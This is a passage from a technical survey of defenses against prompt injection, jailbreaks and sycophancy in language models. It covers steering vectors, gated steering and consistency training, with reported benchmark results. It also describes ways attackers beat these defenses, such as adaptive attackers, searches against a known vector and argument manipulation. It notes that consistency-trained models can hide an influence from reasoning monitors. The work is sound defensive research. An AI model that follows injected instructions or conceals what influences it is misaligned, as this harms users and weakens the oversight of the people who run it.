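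Changing MELON's reference prompt regularly would have little effect on its performance. Zhu and colleagues tried four other neutral prompts, including one for translation and one for checking grammar. The success rate of fixed attacks stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%, and benign utility between 67.0% and 70.1%. A new prompt might stop an attack tailored to the exact wording of the old one. However, an injection that works only in combination with the user's request would probably go undetected with any of the five prompts, because none of them contains that request.

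## Steering vectors computed in advance

A second run takes extra compute on every request, and an attacker may be able to influence that run's prompt. A steering vector avoids both problems. The developer compares pairs of runs once, before deployment, and stores the average difference as a vector. The model then runs only once for each request, and the serving software adds or subtracts the vector during that run. But every request gets the same correction, regardless of what the model would have done without the harmful influence.

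### From pairs of runs to a stored direction

The developer begins like a researcher doing activation patching, with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. The model runs on both inputs of each pair, and the developer records the activations at a chosen layer. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use the standard formula for the vector at layer $\ell$:

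$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right]$$

Here $x_i^+$ is the input of pair $i$ that shows the behaviour, $x_i^-$ is the one that doesn't, and $h_\ell$ is the activation. Subtracting the two groups' averages gives the same result, so researchers call $v_\ell$ a difference in means. This also works for groups without natural pairs. For example, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones gives a refusal direction. Many models refuse more when this direction is added to their activations and less when it is subtracted.

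At inference, the software changes each activation to

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + m\,v_\ell$$

where the strength $m$ is negative if the aim is to suppress the behaviour.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and a developer has three pairs of runs in which an agent either obeyed or resisted an injected instruction:

| Pair | Obeyed | Resisted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, −1) |
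| 2 | (6, 4) | (3, 3) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (7, 2) | (2, 2) | (5, 0) |

The average difference is (4, 0). The pairs also differ slightly in the second dimension, perhaps because of their topics, but those differences cancel. If a new injection puts the live run at (6, 3), subtracting the vector gives (2, 3), which is close to the states in which the agent resisted.

### Finding a direction that changes behaviour

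A direction can separate obeyed from resisted instructions perfectly and still be useless as a defense. It may only reflect a decision that the model has made elsewhere, in which case changing it has no effect on the decision. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, therefore tests candidate directions by intervening on them. CounterSteer is a defense against indirect prompt injection, and its recipe has five steps, which the developer repeats for every model:

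1. Run the model on tool results that contain an injected instruction. The versions vary in how much authority the instruction claims, what it requests and whether the surrounding context tells the model to follow it. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 24 samples in 24 versions gave 576 runs.
2. Compute the difference in means between the runs in which the model followed the instruction and those in which it resisted. Before this, subtract the average for each combination of sample, requested action and context, so that the topic can't become part of the direction.
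3. Rank the candidates by whether separate parts of the data give similar directions, and by whether a direction still separates the two groups at a level of claimed authority left out of the fit.
4. Subtract each remaining direction during new attacks, then add it. Subtracting must make the model follow fewer injections and adding must make it follow more, while the model continues to make tool calls at its normal rate.
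5. Refit the chosen direction on the full set of samples, and select the layers and strength.

The requirement about tool calls matters because a model that stops making them also stops obeying attackers. Two directions that had looked good in the data failed the fourth step. One separated attacks cleanly on held-out samples, but attack success was 29.9% with steering and 30.3% without it. The other represented whether text comes from the user, and steering along it had no effect on Qwen3-30B at the strength tested. But a direction of the same kind changed how often gpt-oss-20b obeyed, and the deployed vector includes some of it.

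Adding the chosen direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. Gemma 4 31B already followed every injection in its test, so adding the direction couldn't raise the rate, and the causal evidence for that model comes only from subtracting the direction.

Russinovich didn't apply the third step strictly. The similarity score for GLM-4.5-Air was 0.31 to 0.33, well below the reference value of 0.70, but the direction passed the later tests and went into use.

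### The edit and its cost

CounterSteer edits the residual stream at a few layers, three for each of the five models tested. If $\hat d$ is the chosen direction scaled to length one, the edit is

$$h' = |h|\,\frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat d}{|h - \alpha\sigma\hat d|}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fitting data along the direction, and $\alpha$ sets how many standard deviations to subtract. The division and multiplication restore the vector's original length, so the edit only rotates the state. For example, with $h = (3, 4)$, $\hat d = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha\sigma = 3$, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and restoring the length of 5 gives (0, 5).

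The steering strengths are large, from 5 to 12 standard deviations. But the software edits only the tokens of tool results, and only during prefill. It doesn't edit the user's request, the system prompt or the model's own words, though later tokens attend to the edited results through the KV cache. The software needs the start and end of each tool result, but it doesn't have to find the injection. A request without tool results gets exactly the same output as it would without steering.

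Russinovich measured a median prefill time of 0.181 seconds with the edit and 0.182 without it, and found no difference in decoding speed or peak memory. Times varied by about 35% between the 21 test episodes, so the measurement could have missed a small slowdown. But the edit needs only a vector subtraction and a rescaling per token at each edited layer. In the earlier example, a second run added 24% to compute even though it shared most of the prompt and skipped the answer. The stored vectors take about 15 kilobytes.

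The edit should also work better with prefix caching than a clamp does. The same text in the same position always gets the same edit, so two requests that begin with the same text, including tool results, can still share a cache.

Preparation takes longer. Recording activations and fitting a direction took 1 to 2.3 hours on a GPU server, and testing took most of the time. Like a clamp, the defense also needs access to the model's activations.

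### Results on five models

Russinovich used a fixed set of 180 attack cases from AgentDojo. For three of the models, Russinovich also used an automated attacker from another benchmark, AutoDojo, which rewrote its injections over six rounds in response to the defended agent's behaviour. Benign utility in the table is a percentage of what the same agent completes without the defense.

| Model | Fixed attacks, undefended | Fixed attacks, defended | Benign utility | Adaptive attacks, undefended | Adaptive attacks, defended |
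|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 37.7% | 30.7% |

The 94.4% for gpt-oss-20b falls to 85.2% without a correction for unusual characters. Steering sometimes made the model write an unusual kind of space, which failed AgentDojo's exact text checks. The 100% for Llama doesn't mean much because the undefended agent completed only 13 to 15 of 56 tasks.

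Most of the fixed attacks that still worked against CounterSteer were in cases where the user had told the agent to follow a document. CounterSteer isn't meant to cover these cases, which made up 36 of the 180. On gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate was 0% across the other 141 cases with a valid result, compared with 39% for the undefended agent.

Some competing defenses let through fewer attacks than CounterSteer but made the agent much less useful. In a separate comparison on gpt-oss-20b, the classifier PIGuard let through 1.1% of attacks but reduced benign utility to 58.2%, while CounterSteer let through 9.1% with benign utility of 90.6%. None of the defenses in that comparison runs the model twice, so the results don't show how CounterSteer compares with MELON or AttriGuard.

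### Attacks on a known vector

On gpt-oss-20b, the adaptive attacker's four starting texts succeeded 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of rewriting raised this only to 17.5%. The agent was most vulnerable on banking tasks, where attacks succeeded 45.8% of the time. The most successful attack there was a false line on a bill, which contains no instruction for the vector to suppress. The defense barely helped on Llama.

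Six is a small number of rounds for an attacker. He et al. allowed up to 200 attempts per case against AttriGuard. Russinovich acknowledges that longer searches against CounterSteer remain untested.

Because the vector is fixed, an attacker who obtains the file can study it in advance. Russinovich gave an automated search the exact vector and strength used on gpt-oss-20b, and let it compute through the defended model which extra words would make an injection work. The search succeeded in 2 of 52 cases (95% interval 1% to 13%).

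The search may have been weak, however. Its texts worked in 22 cases on the undefended model, compared with 26 for the plain injection, and it only added words to the end of the injection. Nobody has yet tested injections written to contain as little as possible of the direction that the defense subtracts, an obvious way to exploit a known vector.

Russinovich tested one attack on the formula itself. The edit subtracts a fixed amount, so it rotates a long activation vector less than a short one. Text whose activations were 25% longer would raise attack success from 9.6% to 59.6% on one set of tests. But of the 14 ways of writing such text that were tested, the best lengthened the injected instruction's activations by only 0.6%.

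In another test, gpt-oss-20b received 2,018 injections that had succeeded against other models in a public contest. They worked in 128 of 2,052 episodes without the defense and in none with it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the injections failed in 94% of episodes even without the defense.

### Manipulated arguments

CounterSteer is much weaker against data-flow attacks, which keep the user's tool call but change one of its arguments. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of each data-flow attack on gpt-oss-20b, and at least one wording worked in 13 of 18 cases. For attacks that sought a different tool call, at least one of 24 wordings worked in 3 of 18 cases.

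The defense reduced the success rate of individual attempts at changing an argument from 70.8% to 30.3%. But an attacker who can try many wordings needs only one to work, and mild wordings that only corrected a value were among the most effective. The developer had fitted the direction partly on instructions that claimed authority. The defense reduced attack success by 65% to 79% on instructions that made such a claim, compared with 34% on instructions that didn't.

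How well the defense works also depends on where the model settles on a value. Russinovich trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations whether a manipulation would succeed. At the injected text they did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53, but where the model writes the argument the AUC was 0.82 to 0.90. The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning, then adopted the value about 1,300 characters into its output. By then it was processing its own output, which the defense doesn't edit.

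With steering during generation as well, the search still succeeded in 11 of 18 cases, and four of a separate set of 65 attacks worked, down from five. Of the defenses tested, only one, which retrained the model, stopped nearly all of these manipulations.

### What a fixed vector leaves out

In the two-dimensional example, subtracting (4, 0) corrected an injected request at (6, 3). The same subtraction would move a harmless request from (2, 3) to (−2, 3). A clamp would leave that request unchanged because its live and reference states are already the same. If an attack moves a request from (2, 3) to (2, 7), the steering vector gives (−2, 7), which leaves the attack's change to the second coordinate in place and wrongly shifts the first by −4.

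In general, let $\delta_i$ be the change that the harmful influence causes in request $i$. A clamp on the full state subtracts $\delta_i$, while steering subtracts the same vector $\bar\delta$ every time, multiplied by a strength $s$. The remaining error is $\delta_i - s\bar\delta$. Even if every attack caused exactly the same change, most requests contain no attack and have $\delta_i = 0$. If a share $p$ of requests contains one, the average squared error is

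$$|\bar\delta|^2\left[p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2\right]$$

Activations are distorted least at $s = p$. With one attack per hundred requests, that strength would remove only 1% of an attack's effect. A useful defense has to be much stronger, so it will distort ordinary requests somewhat. CounterSteer limits the distortion by editing only tool results.

The distortion can still matter when the agent has to think about what it has read. Russinovich placed standard test questions inside tool results and edited them at the strength used for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy didn't change on school mathematics but fell from 81.0% to 70.2% on MMLU. Success on an instruction-following test fell from 67.2% to 52.0%, which is partly the vector's intended effect. Much of the damage seems to come from the size of the edit. In an early run, the chosen direction reduced benign utility by 14.5 points, while two random directions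 of the same size reduced it by 21.8 and 27.3.

Fixed vectors have had less success against sycophancy. In Yang and Yeung's benchmark, steering improved resistance to pressure but made the model less responsive to evidence. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, found that the strength of a difference-in-means vector was hard to set. Across three models and three datasets, the rank correlation between strength and intended effect averaged −0.12, where 1 would mean that every increase in strength increased the effect. In one model, honesty rose at moderate strength, collapsed at higher strength and partly recovered at the highest.

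Chen and colleagues argue that one vector can't represent sycophancy because sycophancy consists of several behaviours with different directions. Their alternative rescales each activation, more strongly in a subspace of 100 to 150 dimensions, and had an average correlation of 0.92. The size of the edit depends on the request, but the method still has no information about what the model would have answered without the user's opinion.

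A fixed vector may work better for injections than for user messages because a developer usually wants the model to treat every tool result the same way, using its facts and ignoring its commands. The right correction for a user's message depends on whether the user has supplied evidence, which a vector computed beforehand can't reflect.

### Steering only some requests

A gate can reduce the distortion by deciding from the live activations how strongly to steer:

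$$h \leftarrow h + m\,g(h)\,v$$

The gate $g(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1. Static steering, including CounterSteer, has no gate, which is the same as setting $g = 1$ everywhere. In the example, a gate that switches on only when the first coordinate exceeds 4 would correct the attack at (6, 3) and leave the harmless request at (2, 3) unchanged.

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) uses an on-off gate. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes it, the developer stores a behaviour vector and a condition vector, and the software adds the behaviour vector whenever the current activation is similar enough to the condition vector. Probe-gated methods instead use a trained classifier to determine whether to steer. In one such method, DSAS, as described in *GAPS* (2026), the classifier's output also sets the steering strength, so a weak sign of unwanted behaviour leads to a weak correction.

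Another kind of gate checks whether the stored pairs are relevant to the request. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the steering strength for prompts unlike the examples used to compute the vector, and sets it to zero for the most unusual ones. This makes sense in ordinary use, since the vector may not suit such prompts, but it would be risky in a defense because an attacker could avoid steering by writing an unusual prompt.

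AlphaSteer, a defense against jailbreaks, learns its correction instead of switching a fixed one on and off:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta P h$$

The matrix $P$ maps typical harmless activations to nearly zero, so the edit barely changes them, and $\Delta$ turns whatever remains into a push towards refusal, with strength $\lambda$. In practice, harmless requests can still leave a remainder. Dang and colleagues found that, with AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% and Gemma-2-9B refused 20.8%. With their own competing defense, the rates were 1.2%, 1.2% and 5.2%.

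It is still unclear which of these designs works best. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, compared static steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and probe-gated steering on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. In November 2026, five months after publication, Mitra announced that the experimental results were unsupported because of errors in the evaluation code. What remains is a theoretical argument that a defense that decides whether to act by comparing one layer's activations with a harmless reference will miss any attack whose activations look harmless at that layer, even if it checks at every token. In the example, an attack at (3.9, 8) would pass the gate. The argument doesn't show how easily an attacker can find such a prompt.

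CounterSteer avoids this weakness by always steering. Russinovich compared it with AGRI, which uses a probe to detect injections and then inserts a passage into the model's reasoning. On gpt-oss-20b, adaptive attacks on AGRI succeeded 14.3% of the time, slightly less often than against CounterSteer, but AGRI's benign utility was only 78.0%. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI kept full utility, but attacks succeeded 41.1% of the time. In many cases the probe detected the attack and the software inserted the passage, but the model still followed the attacker's instructions.

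### Side effects on refusals

A vector meant for one behaviour can change others. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five methods of finding vectors that make models refuse fewer harmless requests, and included examples meant to preserve refusals of harmful ones. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe, and the range of changes in that share across the five methods, in percentage points.

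| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change | With jailbreak prompts, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

A developer who tested these vectors only on requests without jailbreak prompts would have concluded that most were safe. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak prompt moves a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones.

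These vectors were meant to reduce refusals, not to serve as defenses, but even a vector for output format can weaken safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three older models towards writing JSON, a structured data format, or towards complying with harmless requests. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON outputs by 6 to 13 percentage points. Both kinds of vector also made the models easier to jailbreak, and the success rates of automated attacks rose above 80% in some tests. Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that steering makes the first few words of an answer less likely to be a refusal, and the model then continues from those words.

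Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to overlap with the refusal direction. When they steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, a simple jailbreak worked more often with vectors that pointed away from refusal. The overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest. Sycophancy vectors pointed away from refusal, so subtracting one as a defense should make the model refuse more. That could help against jailbreaks, but a vector aligned with refusal also made Qwen models reject many more harmless requests.

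Removing the overlap is simple. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

$$v_\perp = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

For $v = (4, 0)$ and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the correction gives (2.56, −1.92), which is perpendicular to $\hat r$. In tests by Li and colleagues, the correction reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 11% to 25%. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers restore part of what the correction removed.

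CounterSteer should have fewer such side effects because it doesn't edit the user's message, though a developer would still have to test whether edited tool results weaken later refusals.

A vector file from someone else may also have been tampered with to weaken refusals. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same correction, under the name refusal-direction orthogonalisation, as a safeguard before using the file. In the paper's tests, it removed about 82% of the added jailbreak success, probably because tampered vectors cause most of their harm through the refusal direction.

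## Training the model to behave as it would on the reference prompt

Unlike a steering vector, training can correct each request differently. The developer writes pairs of prompts, runs the model on the reference prompt in each pair, and adjusts the model's weights until it behaves the same way on the prompts that contain the harmful influence. After training, the model still runs only once per request, so a request needs no more compute than before, and an attacker has no reference prompt to tamper with.

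Researchers call this method consistency training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* compares two versions, one that trains the model to match its answers on the reference prompt and one that trains it to match its activations on that prompt.

### The two losses

Each training pair has a reference prompt, such as a plain question, and a wrapped prompt, which adds a user's wrong suggestion or a jailbreak. In output consistency training, the model first answers the reference prompt, and the developer saves the answer $y$. Fine-tuning then makes that answer more likely on the wrapped prompt by minimizing

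$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training and $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token. A model that picks "4" when asked for 2 + 2 learns to pick "4" when the user has also said they like "5".

Activation consistency training doesn't use the answer. It matches the model's residual stream while the model reads the prompt:

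$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,\,t}\; \big\|h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x_{\text{ref}})\big\|^2$$

The mean covers every layer $\ell$ and every token $t$ in the prompts' shared ending, and $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. If a token's state is (6, 3) in the wrapped prompt and (2, 3) in the reference prompt, it contributes 16 to the mean. The reference state stays fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by moving the wrapped state towards it.

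A jailbreak and the plain request behind it may share only about six chat-template tokens at the end. Patching those tokens leaves the model's attention to the jailbreak unchanged, but training changes the weights that determine how the model uses the earlier text at those tokens.

### Sycophancy, jailbreaks and direct patching

The researchers trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. For jailbreaks, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the version wrapped in a jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and how often jailbreaks from the ClearHarm benchmark succeeded.

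| Model | Avoids sycophancy, untrained | Activation training | Output training | Jailbreak success, untrained | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
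| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but output training stopped many more jailbreaks. It also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On 105 harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, Gemini answered 98.1% before training, 95.2% after activation training and 73.1% after output training. The researchers expect that also training on such prompts with proper answers would reduce these refusals, but they tested both methods without this addition.

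On Gemma 2 2B, activation training scored 64%, close to the 65% from patching a single layer but far below the 86% from patching every layer at every prompt position. Training only on the shared ending probably explains part of the shortfall.

### Prompt injection and a trained attacker

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied both methods to prompt injection in five models that reason before answering. Each model was trained on 500 pairs with an injection and 500 ordinary instructions. The reference prompt contained the task and clean data, and the wrapped prompt added an injected instruction to the data. Activation training requires computing the clean activations only once, so the researchers computed and stored them before training.

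On each of three benchmarks of fixed attacks, at most 7.1% of attacks succeeded against the two Qwen3 models and Gemma 4 E4B after training with either method. GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning remained more vulnerable. On GPT-OSS-20B, 22% to 39% of attacks succeeded after activation training, compared with 4% to 28% after output training.

For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate small model to attack each defended model. The attacker wrote text to append to the data, and its reward depended mainly on whether the defended model began its answer with the word "Hacked". Each attacker made about 19,200 attempts during training, far more than the six rounds of rewriting used against CounterSteer. It then had eight tries at each of 108 new examples, and the attack on an example counted as successful if any try worked. The figures for fixed attacks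 come from the same benchmark, AlpacaFarm, but are averages over attack types.

| Model | Fixed attacks, undefended | Activation training | Output training | Adaptive attacks, undefended | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
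| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 39.3% | 27.6% | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 76.9% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

Gemma had seemed almost immune to the fixed attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded against both versions nearly every time. Activation training held up better than output training on most models, though the attacker still succeeded on more than half of the examples for both Qwen models. Output training did better only on Phi-4-reasoning, but it reduced that model's accuracy on one benchmark's clean tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%. Activation training also reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the same tasks, from 88.8% to 72.1%.

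These tests covered single exchanges without tools. The attacker tried only to obtain one harmless word, so the tests didn't measure how often an attacker could make an agent send an email or transfer money. Shah and colleagues also didn't test attackers with access to the model's gradients.

In a separate test, they trained the models against jailbreaks and gave another trained attacker 40 attempts per harmful request. The attacker succeeded on 0% to 33% of requests after activation training and on 1% to 57% after output training. This reverses the ranking from the earlier study, which used fixed jailbreaks and models that did not reason before answering.

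The reasoning may explain the reversal. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's reasoning with text from the undefended model that argued for complying. Models given activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those given output training often complied. Output training teaches a refusal together with the reasoning that leads to it, so replacing the reasoning can remove the refusal, whereas activation training acts on the tokens just before the reasoning starts.

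Output training sometimes works better than activation training. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested both against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Output training eliminated the attacks' effect in two models. Activation training gave the models almost nothing to learn from, probably because the tokens before the inserted words are the same in both prompts, so their activations already match. Output training also nearly eliminated the distressed responses that Gemma 3 27B gives after a user repeatedly rejects its work, whereas activation training made them more common.

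### What the model learns from its own answers

Output training uses answers that the model wrote before training started. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model trained on such a fixed set tends to memorise its wording. In their alternative, the model answers the wrapped prompt at every training step, and a frozen copy of the original model scores the same answer under the reference prompt. For each token, the training signal is

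$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x_{\text{ref}},\, y_{<t})$$

A large value means the model favours a token much more than the copy does, and training makes that token less likely. This resembles contrasting next-token probabilities at inference, but the comparison happens only during training.

Averaged over three models, this method reduced sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while ordinary output training reduced them to 11.2%. It also largely avoided losses of ability, whereas ordinary training in one case lowered scores on a mathematics test by 28 points. The new method resisted a trained jailbreak attacker in about 99% of cases. The paper's abstract gives 87% for the ordinary method, but its introduction gives 87% as the attacker's success rate. The abstract is probably right, since the attacker in Shah and colleagues'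 tests broke output-trained versions of two of the same models on only 1% and 30% of requests.

Output training can also teach a model to hide an influence that still affects it. The saved answer comes from a prompt without the user's suggestion, so it never mentions one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that when a suggestion or similar cue still changed the trained model's answer, the model mentioned the cue much less often than before training. This makes the remaining sycophancy harder to detect by monitoring the model's reasoning.

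Their method rewards only how often the model follows the cue. If it does so at rate $p$ on the wrapped prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ on the reference prompt, each answer gets the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With rates of 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the cue gets −0.21 and any other answer gets +0.14, whatever the reasoning mentions. On types of cue absent from training, the method reduced sycophancy at least as much as output training did, and it mostly preserved the model's tendency to mention the cue.

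The training needed only 64 questions, but each round used 128 answers per question under each of two prompts, or 16,384 answers in total. The formula would also work with a set of prompts that all contain some influence, by moving the rate for each prompt towards the average. This could help where nobody can write a clean prompt, but Imran and colleagues used a clean reference in all their experiments.

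All of these methods copy the model's behaviour on the reference prompt, including any mistakes. Africa and Mani (2026) demonstrated this risk in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using models they had deliberately made sycophantic. Activation training raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Output training raised it by 10.0 points, but that result varied too much between runs to be statistically significant. The models' answers to the clean prompts were often already sycophantic, which Africa and Mani think explains why their results differ from the 2025 results.

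### Compiling the clamp into one run

Yang and Yeung tried to train a replacement for the reference run. They attached a small gated module to the model at the layer where their clamp acts. The module gets only the live run's state and learns to correct it so that the model gives the right answer. In a simpler method, they trained a module to predict the 16 numbers that the clamp would copy from the reference run.

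| Method | Runs per request | Resist | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp, full vector | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clamp, 16 dimensions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Gated module trained on answers | 1 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Module trained to match coordinates | 1 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

The gated module is worse than the 16-dimensional clamp at resisting pressure but seems at least as good at using evidence. Its scores come from only 50 episodes, and the 95% interval for its resist score is 0.60 to 0.84.

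Yang and Yeung conclude that the reference run supplies something their modules fail to recover, but they don't claim that a single run lacks the necessary information. In their benchmark, the live prompt contains every clue in the reference prompt, so the model has enough information to work out the answer it would give without pressure. By the late layer where the module acts, the live run may no longer hold that answer, or may hold it in a form that a small module can't extract. The large difference between the two modules also suggests that the training method accounts for part of the gap with the reference run, so a better method might improve on 0.73.

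### Losing the ability to update

The greatest danger is that the model learns to ignore evidence as well as pressure. Yang and Yeung fine-tuned one model only to resist pressure. It kept its answer under three kinds of pressure absent from its training, but followed new evidence in only 1% of cases. Training a model both to resist pressure and to follow evidence could produce good scores for both on familiar prompts, but it cost more and the model showed signs of having memorised the templates.

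The standard consistency pairs for sycophancy carry the same risk. The wrapped prompt adds only a wrong opinion, so a model could reach a very low training loss by learning to ignore everything users add. The 2025 study measured general ability on questions with no user opinion, which can't reveal this problem. Its researchers acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four open models on four datasets. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim. The researchers then trained each model to prefer answers that withstood pressure.

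This training made the models give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the models also became less likely to correct a mistake after at least one kind of note. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in fell by 33 points, but its rate of correcting mistakes fell by 49 to 54 points. In other cases, the rate of correcting mistakes fell by only one to three points. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because the same Llama model gave in less and corrected more mistakes on questions about obscure people and things. Adding examples of justified corrections to the training helped, but in seven of the 16 combinations the models still didn't improve on both measures.

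Ma and colleagues suggest that pressure and evidence act through some of the same parts of the model. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving in to pressure were also among the top 50 for justified corrections. The researchers then steered the models after removing the overlap between the two behaviours' directions. This raised the number of settings that improved updating on evidence without increasing surrender to pressure from 5 to 10 out of 36. But the study's evidence always supported the right answer, so a model that believed all of it would have scored perfectly on updating.

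*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reached a similar conclusion two months later with newer models and both true and false claims. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted suggestions from sources described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were false, so rejecting some of them was useful.

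The stronger evidence comes from changing individual models. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models, choosing the weights using only examples of sycophancy. General abilities were almost unaffected and sycophancy fell, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection with new examples of sycophancy, they found 70% to 85% of the same weights. When they used only claims from reliable sources, they found about a third, so the mechanisms behind sycophancy and accepting reliable claims overlap but are not identical.

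Shapira and colleagues think that separating the two behaviours will probably require targeted training, and nobody has yet solved this problem. One could build prompt pairs the way Yang and Yeung build their reference prompts, with the same evidence in both prompts and pressure in only one. The saved answer would then already reflect the evidence. The mixed results of training on both goals suggest that such pairs might help but not fully solve the problem.

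### What the developer still has to provide

Someone still has to write the reference prompts, but this is much easier offline. The developer knows which words are harmful because they added them to a clean prompt, and can discard pairs where the model answers the clean prompt badly. The trained model then has to handle real messages that mix evidence with pressure, and attacks unlike any in the pairs.

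Training also requires the ability to change the model's weights. A provider's fine-tuning service may be enough for output training. Activation training also requires access to the model's activations, as a clamp does.

The developer must repeat the work for each new model, because the saved answers and activations should come from that model. In the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on sycophancy examples answered by the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but was 89.1% after training on its own answers. Answers from the previous Gemini generation did far less damage in the jailbreak experiments, so the age and quality of the model that wrote the answers seem to matter.

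Each round of training also requires new safety tests, including tests of behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change. Africa and Mani ran a standard test of harmful compliance before and after consistency training. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Later fine-tuning for a particular product could weaken the defense, and Shah and colleagues haven't tested whether theirs would still work afterward.
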